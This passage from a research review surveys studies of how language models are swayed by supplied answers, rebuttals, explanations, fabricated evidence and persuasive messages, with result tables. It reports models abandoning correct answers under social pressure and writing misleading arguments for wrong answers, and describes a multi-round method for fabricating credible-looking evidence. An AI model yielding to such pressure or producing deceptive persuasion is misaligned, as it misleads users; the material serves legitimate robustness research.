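All three judges mostly followed the supplied answer. Adding explanations made Llama 2 and Mixtral slightly less likely to follow it and Falcon slightly more likely. Anagnostidis and Bulian suggest that a judge can detect a flawed argument when it is written out.

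Their best evidence comes from an extra test on grade-school arithmetic, in which the wrong options were random numbers between 1 and 1,000. Llama 2 accepted 98% of the wrong recommendations without an explanation and only 16% with one. But this is an easy case, because an argument for a random number must contain either a glaring error or correct working that leads to a different number.

The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the judges as swayed "irrespective of the quality of the explanation". The arithmetic result shows that this can't be literally true. Anagnostidis and Bulian also didn't rate the explanations' quality. They only checked that each one argued for the intended option, and compared explanations for right options with explanations for wrong ones. Mixtral, the judge that best distinguished the two kinds, resisted wrong recommendations more on the datasets where it scored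 well without advice.

#### Authority, confidence and several advocates

Anagnostidis and Bulian varied authority by giving the judge and advocate models personas ranging from a six-year-old to a university professor. Judges with junior personas deferred to advocates of every level, while judges with senior personas deferred more to senior advocates. The differences were small. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stated authority, because the persona also changed how the advocate wrote. For example, an advocate playing a six-year-old wrote like one. Stating that the advocate was more confident also made the judge somewhat more confident in the recommended option.

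The judge's size affected influence more than the advocate's size did. With a 70B advocate, influence was 0.712 when the judge was the 7B version of Llama 2 and 0.927 when it was the 70B version. Replacing a 7B advocate with a 70B one raised influence by at most 0.044.

When Mixtral was given explanations for several options at once, it distinguished right options from wrong ones better than when it was given only one, but it was still less accurate than without advice. Such a loss is hard to avoid in these experiments because the advocate recommends every option equally often. Its advice on a four-option question is therefore right only 25% of the time, and any judge that gives weight to it will tend to lose accuracy. The results don't show what effect explanations from a reliable source would have.

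#### Prompts meant to reduce the influence

Anagnostidis and Bulian tried three remedies. They told the judge to be critical of added opinions or ignore them completely, began its reply with a statement that it was disregarding them, and added five solved examples in which the judge answered correctly whatever the advocate recommended.

Most of the remedies did little. Telling Llama 2 to completely ignore the explanations raised their influence from 0.865 to 0.897, and the five examples raised it to 0.959. The most effective combinations lowered the influence to 0.760 for Llama 2, 0.725 for Mixtral and 0.723 for Falcon, so every judge still chose the recommended option more than 70% of the time. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B to disregard explanations worked, but Anagnostidis and Bulian report the result only for wrong answers. A model trained this way may ignore good explanations too.

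These tests also weaken the finding that explanations reduce influence. In the full results, which cover 48 combinations of judge and prompt, adding an explanation lowered influence in 22, raised it in 23 and made no difference in three.

### Rebuttals to a model's own answer

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found a much clearer effect in the opposite direction. They had eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models, answer multiple-choice questions with written reasoning. For each model, they collected questions that another model had answered differently, then challenged the first model with that answer in the next turn of the conversation.

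About half of the first answers were right. Whenever the first answer was wrong, the challenge came from a model that had answered correctly. The arguments therefore came from real attempts to answer the question, unlike those of an advocate told which option to defend.

In three formal challenges, the model had to assess the other model's full reasoning, the same reasoning with half of the sentences cut, or just the other model's answer. Three other challenges were casual: "Are you sure? I think the answer is C", "The answer should be C", and a one-sentence remark about the point where the two arguments first diverged. A separate judging format put the question and both responses in a fresh prompt, and the model had to decide which response was correct.

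The formal challenges persuaded the models more often when they included more reasoning. The models adopted the challenger's answer 24.1% of the time when they saw only the answer, 43.3% with truncated reasoning and 56.1% with the full reasoning. But "The answer should be C", which gave no reason, persuaded them 84.5% of the time.

Kim and Khashabi judge the benefit by subtracting the share of right answers abandoned from the share of wrong answers corrected. They describe the result, 24.6 points for the judging format, as a net gain in accuracy. Since about half of the first answers were right, the actual gain was about half as large. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the general rule for any challenge:

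change in accuracy = (share of first answers wrong × share of those corrected) − (share right × share of those abandoned)

The last three columns below show the results of applying this rule to Kim and Khashabi's averages. The calculation assumes that the two rates stay fixed while the share of right first answers changes, and that either the model or the challenger is right in every disagreement.

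| Challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change if 30% of first answers are right | If 50% | If 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | +17 | +8 | −2 |
| Truncated reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | +26 | +9 | −8 |
| Full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | +33 | +11 | −12 |
| "Are you sure? I think…" | 42.5% | 64.5% | +32 | +11 | −10 |
| Point of divergence | 38.1% | 58.8% | +30 | +10 | −9 |
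| "The answer should be…" | 75.7% | 92.9% | +42 | +9 | −25 |
| Judging format | 31.1% | 55.7% | +30 | +12 | −5 |

Compared with the bare formal answer, the full reasoning adds about 16 points when the model is usually wrong and 3 when it is right half the time. When the model is right in 70% of the disagreements, the reasoning lowers accuracy by about 10 points. The judging format gives the largest gain only in the middle column, which matches the even split that Kim and Khashabi chose. When the model is usually wrong, the blunt contradiction works best because the model nearly always switches to the supplied answer.

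#### Room to reason

Kim and Khashabi attribute the advantage of the judging format to its neutral framing. But the judging prompt also included an instruction to analyse both arguments before answering, while the formal challenges allowed only a single-letter reply.

Lee's experiment suggests that how much a model can write in its reply could matter a great deal. Lee told four small open-weight models that their answers seemed wrong and asked if they were sure, without offering an alternative. When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens (words or parts of words), it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. The challenge lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points with the shorter limit, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and raised it by 5.7 points with the longer one.

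*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) also found that writing out reasoning protected right answers from a biased prompt more than it protected wrong ones. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of framing, Kim and Khashabi would need to let models analyse the arguments before replying to a rebuttal as well. Neutral framing didn't help every model. GPT-4o mini adopted the challenger's answer more often as a judge (46.1%) than in the conversation (37.6%).

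### Why the two experiments disagree

The results still conflict when only wrong supplied answers are considered. In Kim and Khashabi's test, adding the full reasoning raised the share of right answers that models abandoned from 16% to 45%. On Anagnostidis and Bulian's arithmetic questions, adding an explanation reduced the share of wrong answers that models accepted from 98% to 16%.

One reason for the difference may be the starting rates. Llama 2 and Mixtral already followed more than 90% of bare recommendations, so explanations could raise the rate only slightly. In Kim and Khashabi's formal prompt, the rate for a bare answer was 24%, which may partly reflect the odd wording. The prompt asked the model to assess "the following reasoning" and then supplied only a letter. When they contradicted the model in ordinary language instead, a bare answer was more persuasive than the full argument,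 as it had been for Llama 2 and Mixtral. But the casual challenges also let the model reply freely, so the wording wasn't the only thing that changed.

Another difference is that Kim and Khashabi's models could see the answer they had already given. *Position Matters More Than Channel* tested this with Qwen3.5-27B on questions it answered correctly only some of the time. A note said that another participant had chosen a different answer, and some versions added a paragraph arguing for it.

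| | No earlier answer shown | Own reasoning and answer shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers abandoned after a wrong note | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| Same, with a false rationale | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Wrong answers corrected after a correct note | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| Same, with a true rationale | 95.0% | 71.4% |

When Qwen's own worked answer was in view, a bare wrong note rarely changed its answer, but a wrong note with an argument often did. The results for the formal rebuttals were similar. True rationales also helped more here than false ones hurt. With the earlier answer in view, the true rationale added 48 points to the corrections and the false one added 19 points to the losses. With no earlier answer, the increases were 15 and 13 points.

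Qwen kept its right answers about as well when the prompt attributed the same worked solution to another participant instead of to Qwen itself. Reasoning also makes models more likely to keep wrong answers. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang found that adding a consistent derivation to a wrong value made models 29 or 41 points less likely to correct it, depending on how the user objected.

But even when Qwen saw no earlier answer, it followed wrong notes more often if they included a rationale, so whether the model saw an earlier answer can't explain why explanations reduced the supplied answer's influence in the older experiment.

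A false rationale raised Qwen's error rate in both positions tested, but by more when it came before the question. On 300 questions that Qwen had answered correctly in every screening test, its error rate was 0.9% without a note. A bare wrong note raised it to 14.3% when placed before the question and to 21.7% when placed after the options. Adding a false rationale raised these rates to 67.2% and 40.4%, increases of 53 and 19 points. In the study's replication with different wording, a paragraph of unrelated everyday sentences about as long as the rationale lowered the error rate by 4 to 7 points, so the extra length alone does not explain the rationale's effect.

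The most likely remaining difference is the quality of the arguments. Llama 2 had to defend whatever option it was given, including random numbers, whereas Kim and Khashabi's challengers defended answers they had reached on their own. A visibly bad argument can lead a model to reject an answer it would otherwise have accepted.

Kim and Khashabi's check is consistent with this. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash score both arguments on a 25-point scale in each of 319 disagreements. When the model had changed its answer, the rebuttal scored 0.89 points higher than the original on average. When it had not, the original scored 2.58 points higher. The scores varied widely in both groups, with standard deviations of 6 to 7 points. Right answers also probably came with better arguments. A direct test would use the same arguments, good and bad, in both the advocate and rebuttal formats.

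### Explanations without a stated answer

A prompt can also contain an explanation that doesn't state the answer. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, tested such explanations on two datasets. In 840 examples from e-SNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In 750 examples from HealthFC, it was to decide whether medical evidence supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it open.

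Dhaini and colleagues had four language models write one-sentence explanations for every example. The models saw the correct label but were told not to state or hint at it. The researchers then fine-tuned four small classifiers, including BERT and RoBERTa, on examples that contained the explanations. They also tested GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B as classifiers, putting the explanations in the prompt without fine-tuning them.

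The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no explanation. The ranges cover the different explanation writers and prompts. The figures for human explanations are calculated from the differences that Dhaini and colleagues report.

| | e-SNLI | HealthFC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small trained models, generated explanations | +8.3 to +19.4 | +3.7 to +7.0 |
| Small trained models, human explanations | +29.0 | +2.7 |
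| Large models, generated explanations | −15.5 to −7.1 | −7.6 to +5.2 |
| Large models, human explanations | +15.5 | −9.0 |

Generated explanations helped the small models on both datasets. They lowered the large models' accuracy on e-SNLI. On HealthFC, only the explanations written by Llama 3 raised the large models' accuracy.

#### Did the explanations clash with the models' own reasoning?

Dhaini and colleagues note that e-SNLI explanations state a logical step, for instance that a standing person can't be sitting, while HealthFC explanations summarise evidence. They suggest that the logical explanations conflicted with the large models' own reasoning. The small models have no comparable reasoning process, so they could use the extra information.

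Their results don't fit this account well. The human explanations for e-SNLI also spell out logical steps, and they raised the large models' accuracy by 15.5 points. On HealthFC, where a summary of the evidence should have helped, human explanations lowered it by 9 points. The prompt asked for a label and then six keywords, so the models didn't write any reasoning that an explanation could contradict. A clash could still occur in the models' internal processing, but the experiment didn't measure that.

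The instruction to hide the label may also explain the result. In one example, the first sentence describes a man leaning on a pay phone while reading a paper, and the second says that he is standing and holding a newspaper. The correct label is that the first sentence implies the second. The human annotator explained that if he is reading a paper, he is reading a newspaper. Gemma 2, avoiding the label, wrote that the paper "could be a newspaper". That uncertain wording could lead a classifier to choose "neither".

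This could also explain why the small models benefited. They were trained on explanations paired with the true labels, so they could learn which label usually goes with a phrase such as "could be". The large models had no such training. If the small models relied on such clues, their gains would overstate the value of explanations in practice, because someone explaining a new example wouldn't normally know its correct label.

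Several tests could separate the two accounts. If hedged wording is the problem, most of the large models' new errors should be "neither" answers, and rewriting the same logical step in definite language should remove many of them. If the explanations conflict with the models' reasoning, accuracy should fall mostly on examples where a model's own written reasoning uses different steps from the explanation, even if both lead to the right label.

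If the clash account were right, models should also do better with explanations from their own family. Dhaini and colleagues found instead that GPT-4o mini and Llama both did best with GPT-4o mini's explanations on e-SNLI and with Llama's on HealthFC. This is only weak evidence against a clash, since a model explaining a label it has been shown may not reason as it would when choosing one. Randomly chosen explanations worked worse than the real ones, so the models did use the explanations' content.

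### Arguments for and against the same answer

Reasons can also change how likely an answer seems without changing which one a model picks. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) paired each of 100 commonsense questions with its correct answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each of the 200 answers. People and 17 language models then rated each answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading one argument, both or neither.

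Supporting arguments raised the language models' average ratings more for wrong answers (0.8 to 1.0 points) than for correct ones (0.3 to 0.4). Opposing arguments lowered the ratings more for correct answers (1.1 to 1.7 points) than for wrong ones (0.5 to 0.8).

Part of this difference comes from the scale, since an answer already rated near 5 can't rise much. But the arguments still made correct and wrong answers look more alike. The table shows how much higher the raters scored correct answers than wrong ones, averaged over the two datasets.

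| Raters | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI models | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Other models | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| People | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Even with both arguments, the gap was only about half to two-thirds as large as with neither. The correct answers still had higher average ratings, so a model that chose the better-rated answer might lose much less accuracy than these figures suggest, but Palta and colleagues did not test this.

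Unlike the models, people rated correct answers lower when they saw a supporting argument, by 0.26 points on one dataset and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it seem less certain. The length of an argument had almost no effect on how much people or models changed their ratings.

Palta and colleagues also report a strong "anchoring effect" because answers with higher initial ratings rose less, or fell more, after an argument. For language models, each extra point in the initial rating went with a change 0.23 to 0.65 points lower, so 35% to 77% of an initial difference between two answers remained after the arguments. But an anchored rating would stay close to where it began, so the change would depend little on the initial rating. Random variation in the initial ratings would produce some of this pattern even without anchoring.

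### Explaining the mistakes in solved examples

Rationales can also appear in few-shot examples, where they explain answers to other questions. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, tested whether models learn more from a mistake when the prompt explains it. Each prompt contained eight solved maths problems in one of three forms:

- the problem and a correct worked answer
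- the problem, a wrong worked answer and a correct one
- the same, with an explanation of the error between the two answers

In one problem, for example, the wrong answer divided the calories in a bag of cookies by the number of bags instead of multiplying, and the explanation identified this mistake. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, and weaker models supplied the wrong answers.

Alazraki and colleagues tested seven models on four datasets. The models had to solve new problems, correct wrong answers, and label answers or individual steps as right or wrong. The prompts with unexplained mistakes did better than those with explained mistakes in 88% of the comparisons, and better than those with only correct answers in 85%.

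Most of the differences were modest. Removing the explanations raised accuracy by an average of 1.9 points on new problems and 2.2 points on corrections, across models and datasets. It raised the models' F1 score for labelling whole answers by more, 6.2 points. Even the strongest models sometimes did better without explanations. WizardLM solved 62.1% of the problems in AQuA, a set of algebra questions, when the mistakes in the prompt were unexplained and 58.0% when they were explained.

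Prompt length alone doesn't explain why the wrong answers help. Alazraki and colleagues increased the number of correct examples from eight to fourteen, which made the two prompts about equally long. The eight examples with mistakes still did better in more than 80% of the comparisons.

Four people also scored 300 of the explanations that models wrote when labelling answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.01 when the prompt showed mistakes with explanations, 0.98 when it showed mistakes without explanations, and 0.68 when it showed only correct answers. Showing the models sample explanations barely improved the explanations they wrote.

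These examples still contained plenty of reasoning, because both the wrong and the correct answers showed each step of the calculation. The models could find the error by comparing the two, and the explanation mostly repeated information already there. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasons are unnecessary when the prompt supplies only a final answer.

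## Persuasive arguments and fabricated evidence for a wrong answer

Many of the rationales in the previous section were written to explain an answer or honestly defend one. Other studies use text written only to convince the reader of a wrong answer. The writer may claim authority, appeal to emotion, repeat the answer, invent evidence, or select true facts that suggest the wrong answer.

The promoted answer is always wrong in these studies, so a model that rejected everything in its prompt would get a perfect score. The studies also need a control in which the model sees the same wrong answer without support, to separate the effect of the persuasion from the effect of the answer itself.

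### How models argue for an answer they have been given

Language models readily write persuasive arguments for a wrong answer if they are given the answer first. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) named this problem *adversarial helpfulness* in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*. It occurs when a model is asked to explain a wrong answer and its explanation makes the answer look right. They gave now-obsolete versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude questions with a wrong answer attached, and told them to convince an audience that the answer was definitely correct. The models only had to find something to say in favour of the answer they were given.

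In one example, the first sentence described two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water. The second said that two boys were throwing pebbles into water. The second sentence follows from the first, but GPT-4 had to defend the label "neutral", meaning that it neither follows from the first nor conflicts with it. GPT-4 argued that the second sentence left out the boys' clothes and the path. That is true, but it only shows that the second sentence is an incomplete summary, and the task was to judge whether it follows from the first or conflicts with it.

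Ajwani and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the tactics in these explanations. On questions like the one about the pebbles, 92% to 95% of the explanations reframed the question. On commonsense questions, 67% to 79% used evidence selectively, while at most 5% appealed to authority. Explanations of right answers may use many of the same tactics, so these figures don't show that the tactics indicate a wrong answer.

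People rated how convincing the wrong commonsense answers were, from 1 to 5, before and after reading an explanation. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 for GPT-3.5's. The first ratings are a noisy control for the effect of the answer alone. Their averages differed by up to 0.78 points, more than any model's explanations added. The wrong answers were the second-best options, so some were defensible, such as that governments sometimes have too much "trouble".

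Three language models also rated the answers, and only two of them gave higher ratings after the explanations. But each rater's average was the same to two decimal places no matter which model had written the explanations, so these ratings are poor evidence about the explanations' content.

### Fabricated evidence

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested false claims that came with invented evidence. They started from 1,600 news articles and had GPT-4.1 write three false claims about each. The easy claims contained obvious errors, the medium ones mixed accurate and false details, and the hard ones stayed close to the article but changed or omitted something important. GPT-4.1 then produced three pieces of evidence for each claim by playing three roles:

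1. A planner drafts short social-media comments that imply the claim is true.
2. A reviewer assesses how authentic each comment seems.
3. A refiner rewrites the comment to fix the weaknesses that the reviewer found.

The second and third steps repeat for up to five rounds. One false claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt phones and internet access across Latin America for hours. The first draft was a comment from someone who expected to be offline that day. After one round, it was a television report citing unnamed experts, and after three, it was a segment on a named national broadcaster with interviews of local astronomers. Across the dataset, the average item grew from 23 to 51 words over three rounds, and the share of items that mentioned one of five major news organisations rose from 0.8% to 26.5%.

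The tested models read a claim with its three pieces of evidence and rated their belief in the claim from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Wan and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or lower as a correct rejection. The table shows the percentage of hard claims that each model rejected.

| Model | Claim alone | With first drafts | After one round | After three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
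| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 99.0 | 38.8 | 25.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.9 | 93.1 | 28.7 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.1 | 92.6 | 46.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 99.6 | 98.0 | 34.9 | 25.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.9 | 86.1 | 25.9 | 16.8 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning | 95.5 | 94.4 | 43.4 | 29.4 |
| Qwen-turbo, no reasoning | 97.9 | 95.5 | 69.5 | 55.0 |

After three rounds, the models had lost between 43.8% and 82.5% of the accuracy they had with the claim alone. Qwen 2.5 72B lost the most, dropping from 95.9% to 16.8%. GPT-5's average belief rating fell from 1.94 with the claim alone to 1.72 with the first drafts, then rose to 3.91 after three rounds.

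The first drafts supported the same claims but mostly had little effect, so supporting a claim in the prompt was not enough to change the models' judgments. Refinement made the evidence longer, more detailed and better sourced at the same time, so the results don't show which change mattered most. Some of these changes go beyond style. If a national broadcaster really had interviewed astronomers about the eclipse, that would be a reason to believe the claim. Two experts on misinformation, who were asked not to look anything up, rated 89.5% of a sample of the evidence as at least moderately credible.

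Every claim in the test was false, so we don't know how often the models would have rejected true claims. They may have scored high without evidence because they tend to reject any unsupported claim, rather than because they could identify these claims as false. The prompt also asked for a judgment "based on the provided evidence", which may have made the models more likely to accept the evidence as true.

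A second test makes lack of knowledge a less likely explanation. It used 250 false claims from existing datasets, all of which GPT-4.1 had recognised as false. GPT-5 rejected 96.0% of them without evidence, 94.0% with first drafts of the evidence and 57.2% after the evidence had been refined three times. This drop of 38.8 percentage points was smaller than the drop on the hard claims.

Reasoning made Qwen-turbo more vulnerable. After three rounds, it rejected 29.4% of the hard claims when it reasoned and 55.0% when it did not. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give more weight to whether the evidence is coherent than to whether it is true. More room to reason helped in Lee's experiment, where the model could work through the question again. But a model can't establish by reasoning alone whether a broadcaster ran a particular segment.

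The fabricated evidence also changed the advice models gave. On 800 questions about what a person should do, GPT-5 changed its recommendation 29% of the time. But Wan and colleagues built these questions from claims on which the evidence had already changed GPT-5's judgment, so the rate for all claims would probably be lower.

### True statements that mislead

A prompt can be misleading even if everything in it is true. For *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 four-option questions about Iran and paired each with a true statement that doesn't answer it. One question asks which country the first wife of the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh came from. It is paired with the statement that he married a German student in 1931, but she was his second wife. His first wife, whom he married in 1914, was Swiss.

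Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted the questions and hints, and two annotators checked and revised them using Wikipedia. In 956 of the 1,000 cases, the hint was about one of the wrong options. The prompt introduced the hint as "a piece of information", and the models had to reply with only an option number. The table gives accuracy in percent for the English questions. In the last column, the prompt also contained a true explanation that supported the right answer.

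| Model | No added text | Misleading fact | Misleading fact and correct explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3 | 24.5 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4o | 57.4 | 44.0 | 98.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0 | 26.4 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 17.0 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 46.7 | 21.9 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.9 | 19.1 | 90.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 44.6 | 18.8 | 77.2 |
| Command R7B | 36.5 | 15.6 | 69.3 |
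| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.0 | 15.5 | 57.3 |

On average, the misleading fact lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 22.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The models chose the option it pointed to 67.1% of the time, up from 22.7% without it. Results in Farsi were similar, although GPT-4o's Farsi score without the misleading fact is identical to its English score with it, which is probably a copying error.

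To avoid this effect, the model needs to check whether the fact in the hint answers the question, which in this example means checking whether the 1931 marriage was Jamalzadeh's first. Checking only whether the fact is true would not help, because every hint is true.

The models also changed their answers in response to hints they hadn't rated as true. When Shafiei and colleagues showed them each English hint by itself, they rated it true only 45.1% of the time, false 12.4% and uncertain 42.3%. Adding a hint changed their answer more often when they had rated it false (43.6%) or uncertain (50.4%) than when they had rated it true (37.6%). One likely reason is that a model that doesn't recognise a fact about Jamalzadeh also has less information about his marriages, which makes its original answer easier to change.

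The stronger models, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, answered about 95% to 99% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained both the correct explanation and the text supporting a wrong answer. The weaker models still lost accuracy. The average across all nine models was 82.5% with both texts, compared with 96.8% with only the correct explanation.

*TruthTrap* doesn't include a version that only names the wrong option. Most hints mention that option or something closely related, so part of the effect could come from the mention alone. If the wrong option is Germany, an unrelated true sentence about Germany or the bare suggestion "Germany" would test this.

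### Does a persuasive style add anything?

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 persuasion strategies taken from psychology. For each of 1,919 facts, such as the city where the writer Eugen Roth worked, a model wrote a message in favour of a false alternative. The same model then read the message and answered the question. The table shows the percentage of questions on which it gave the false answer, for some of the strategies. The GPT-4o figures are approximate averages across four groups of questions.

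| Strategy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None specified | 29.0 | 44.4 | 68.1 | 19 |
| Fluency (easy-to-read wording) | 40.8 | 53.2 | 76.1 | 30 |
| Scarcity | 41.6 | 46.1 | 69.3 | 23 |
| Repetition | 26.0 | 55.3 | 73.1 | 23 |
| Authority | 32.9 | 42.1 | 61.5 | 20 |
| Flattery | 20.8 | 34.1 | 65.5 | 7 |

Fluency raised the success rate by 8 to 12 points in every model. Scarcity, which presents something as rare or limited, had a large effect only on Llama. Repetition worked best on Qwen but slightly lowered the rate in Llama, and flattery lowered it in all four models. Appeals to authority raised it somewhat in Llama and lowered it in Falcon. Each model was both persuader and target, so a low rate could mean that it resisted persuasion well or that it wrote weak messages.

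Ju and colleagues also trained the three open models on pairs of successful and failed messages to make their writing more persuasive. They report improvement under nearly all strategies, but Qwen's success rate fell in eight of the 12 conditions.

In the "none specified" row, the model still wrote a persuasive message but chose its own approach. The table therefore compares kinds of persuasive message with each other, but not with simply stating the false answer. This matters because in Kim and Khashabi's conversations, "The answer should be C" persuaded models more often than a full argument did. Fluency is the strategy closest to pure style, so its gains are the best evidence here that style matters. But each strategy produced a new message, so the easy-to-read ones may also have contained different arguments.

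Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, did test a wrong answer without supporting arguments. They tried to change six models' answers to 1,236 yes/no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech, using up to four persuasive turns per conversation. In one version, every turn repeated the false answer. The other three stated the false answer first and then used logical arguments, claims of credibility or emotional appeals, all written by GPT-4o. After each turn, they asked for the model's answer in a separate question that was not added to the conversation.

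With these plain appeals, the models received no argument until the second turn. Llama 3.2 3B made 82.5% of its changes on the first turn, so the bare answer was enough for most of them. GPT-4o mini kept its answers much longer, so the arguments may have had more effect on it. The main results average the repeated bare answer with the three kinds of argument, so they don't show how much the arguments added.

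Huang and colleagues then modified the appeals in six ways. They measured resistance as 100% minus the share of questions on which a model went from right to wrong within four turns. Questions that the model got wrong from the start therefore count as resistance, which can make a model that knows less look more resistant.

The modifications had inconsistent effects. Presenting the speaker as a supervisor lowered Llama 3.3 70B's resistance on general-knowledge questions from 45.3% to 31.6%, but raised Mistral 7B's from 8.9% to 27.4%. Polite wording raised Llama 3.2 3B's resistance from 4.3% to 23.5%. The clearest effect on GPT-4o mini came from telling it in its instructions that it had low self-esteem, which lowered its resistance by 18 to 20 points on all three datasets.

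The evidence that a persuasive tone makes a model more likely to accept a wrong answer is therefore weak. The evidence that invented support does so is much stronger. In *The Facade of Truth*, GPT-5 rejected almost every hard claim when it was presented alone or with poor support, but accepted most of them when the support named sources and gave details. To isolate the effect of tone, an experiment would have to present the same wrong answer alone, with invented facts in flat language, and with the same facts in persuasive language of equal length.

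### Confidence ratings, training and warnings

Stating how certain they are can make people's beliefs harder to change. Huang and colleagues tested whether the same is true of the models by asking them to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. Average resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Without any of the six modifications, Qwen 2.5 7B's resistance on hate-speech questions dropped from 61.1% to 4.9%. But Mistral 7B's resistance on general knowledge rose from 8.9% to 45.2%. Producing the extra number may have interfered with the models' answers. The ratings could still serve as a warning, since they usually declined over several turns before an answer changed.

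Two other defences worked better, at least on some models. One was an instruction to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The other was fine-tuning on 400 conversations in which the model had given up a right answer. These were rewritten so that the model identified the tactic and kept its answer. The table shows each model's average resistance, in percent, on questions where it had changed its answer in at least one earlier test.

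| Model | No defence | Instruction | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

The instruction achieved most of what fine-tuning did, and on both Llama models it did far better than fine-tuning. Neither test included arguments for a right answer, so the scores don't show whether the models would still accept corrections. Ma and colleagues' pressure-resistant model often didn't accept them.

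Wan and colleagues tried putting a warning above each piece of evidence, in which another model analysed what the evidence was meant to make people believe. After three rounds, GPT-5's accuracy on the hard claims was 25.6% without warnings, 40.5% with warnings from Qwen 2.5 72B, and 64.4% with warnings from GPT-4.1, which had also fabricated the evidence.

These gains may not carry over to a mixture of true and false claims. The warning model had instructions to warn whenever the evidence implied that the claim was true, so genuine evidence for a true claim would also trigger a warning.

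## Offering several candidate answers

Some prompts contain several possible answers instead of a single reference answer. These candidates may be the options of a multiple-choice question, the labels of a classification task, or earlier answers from several models to the same question. The model then has to choose from a list, and the list implies that one of the candidates is right.

A list of candidate answers helps if one of them is right, because the model can find it by ruling out the others. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured this help by making elimination harder. They grouped five questions about the same passage, each with four options, and had models match the questions with a single list of all 20 options. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The longer list didn't cause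 these drops, since every model scored at least as well as it had with four options when the researchers replaced the wrong options with answers to questions from other groups.

A model that always picks from the list is wrong whenever no candidate is right. For such a model, s in the accuracy identity is the share of lists that contain the right answer and w is zero, so accuracy can't exceed s. If a model gets 84% of questions right without a list, it would lose at least 4 percentage points by always picking from lists when only 80% of them contain the right answer.

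### Lists without the right answer

*LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) tested now-obsolete models on three tasks: answering four-option questions about children's stories (MC-Test), assigning a bank customer's message to one of 77 categories (Bank-77), and choosing which of four equations fits a gap in a research paper (EquInfer). The researchers deleted the right option and either added "none-of-them" to the options, mentioned it in the instructions as a possible reply, or gave no sign that the right answer might be missing. The table shows accuracy in percent.

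| Task and prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MC-Test, right option present | 98.7 | 98.3 | 94.2 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Missing, "none" as an option | 80.2 | 49.8 | 43.1 | 40.0 | 96 |
| Missing, "none" in the instructions | 80.4 | 62.2 | 3.8 | 30.3 | 97 |
| Missing, not mentioned | 41.3 | 60.3 | 50.1 | 33.6 | 93 |
| Bank-77, right option present | 69.4 | 65.8 | 42.5 | 45.1 | – |
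| Missing, "none" as an option | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 | – |
| Missing, "none" in the instructions | 6.2 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 | – |
| Missing, not mentioned | 1.6 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 9.3 | – |
| EquInfer, right option present | 44.7 | 55.4 | 30.3 | 29.9 | – |
| Missing, "none" as an option | 1.9 | 8.7 | 38.9 | 5.8 | – |
| Missing, "none" in the instructions | 2.9 | 9.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
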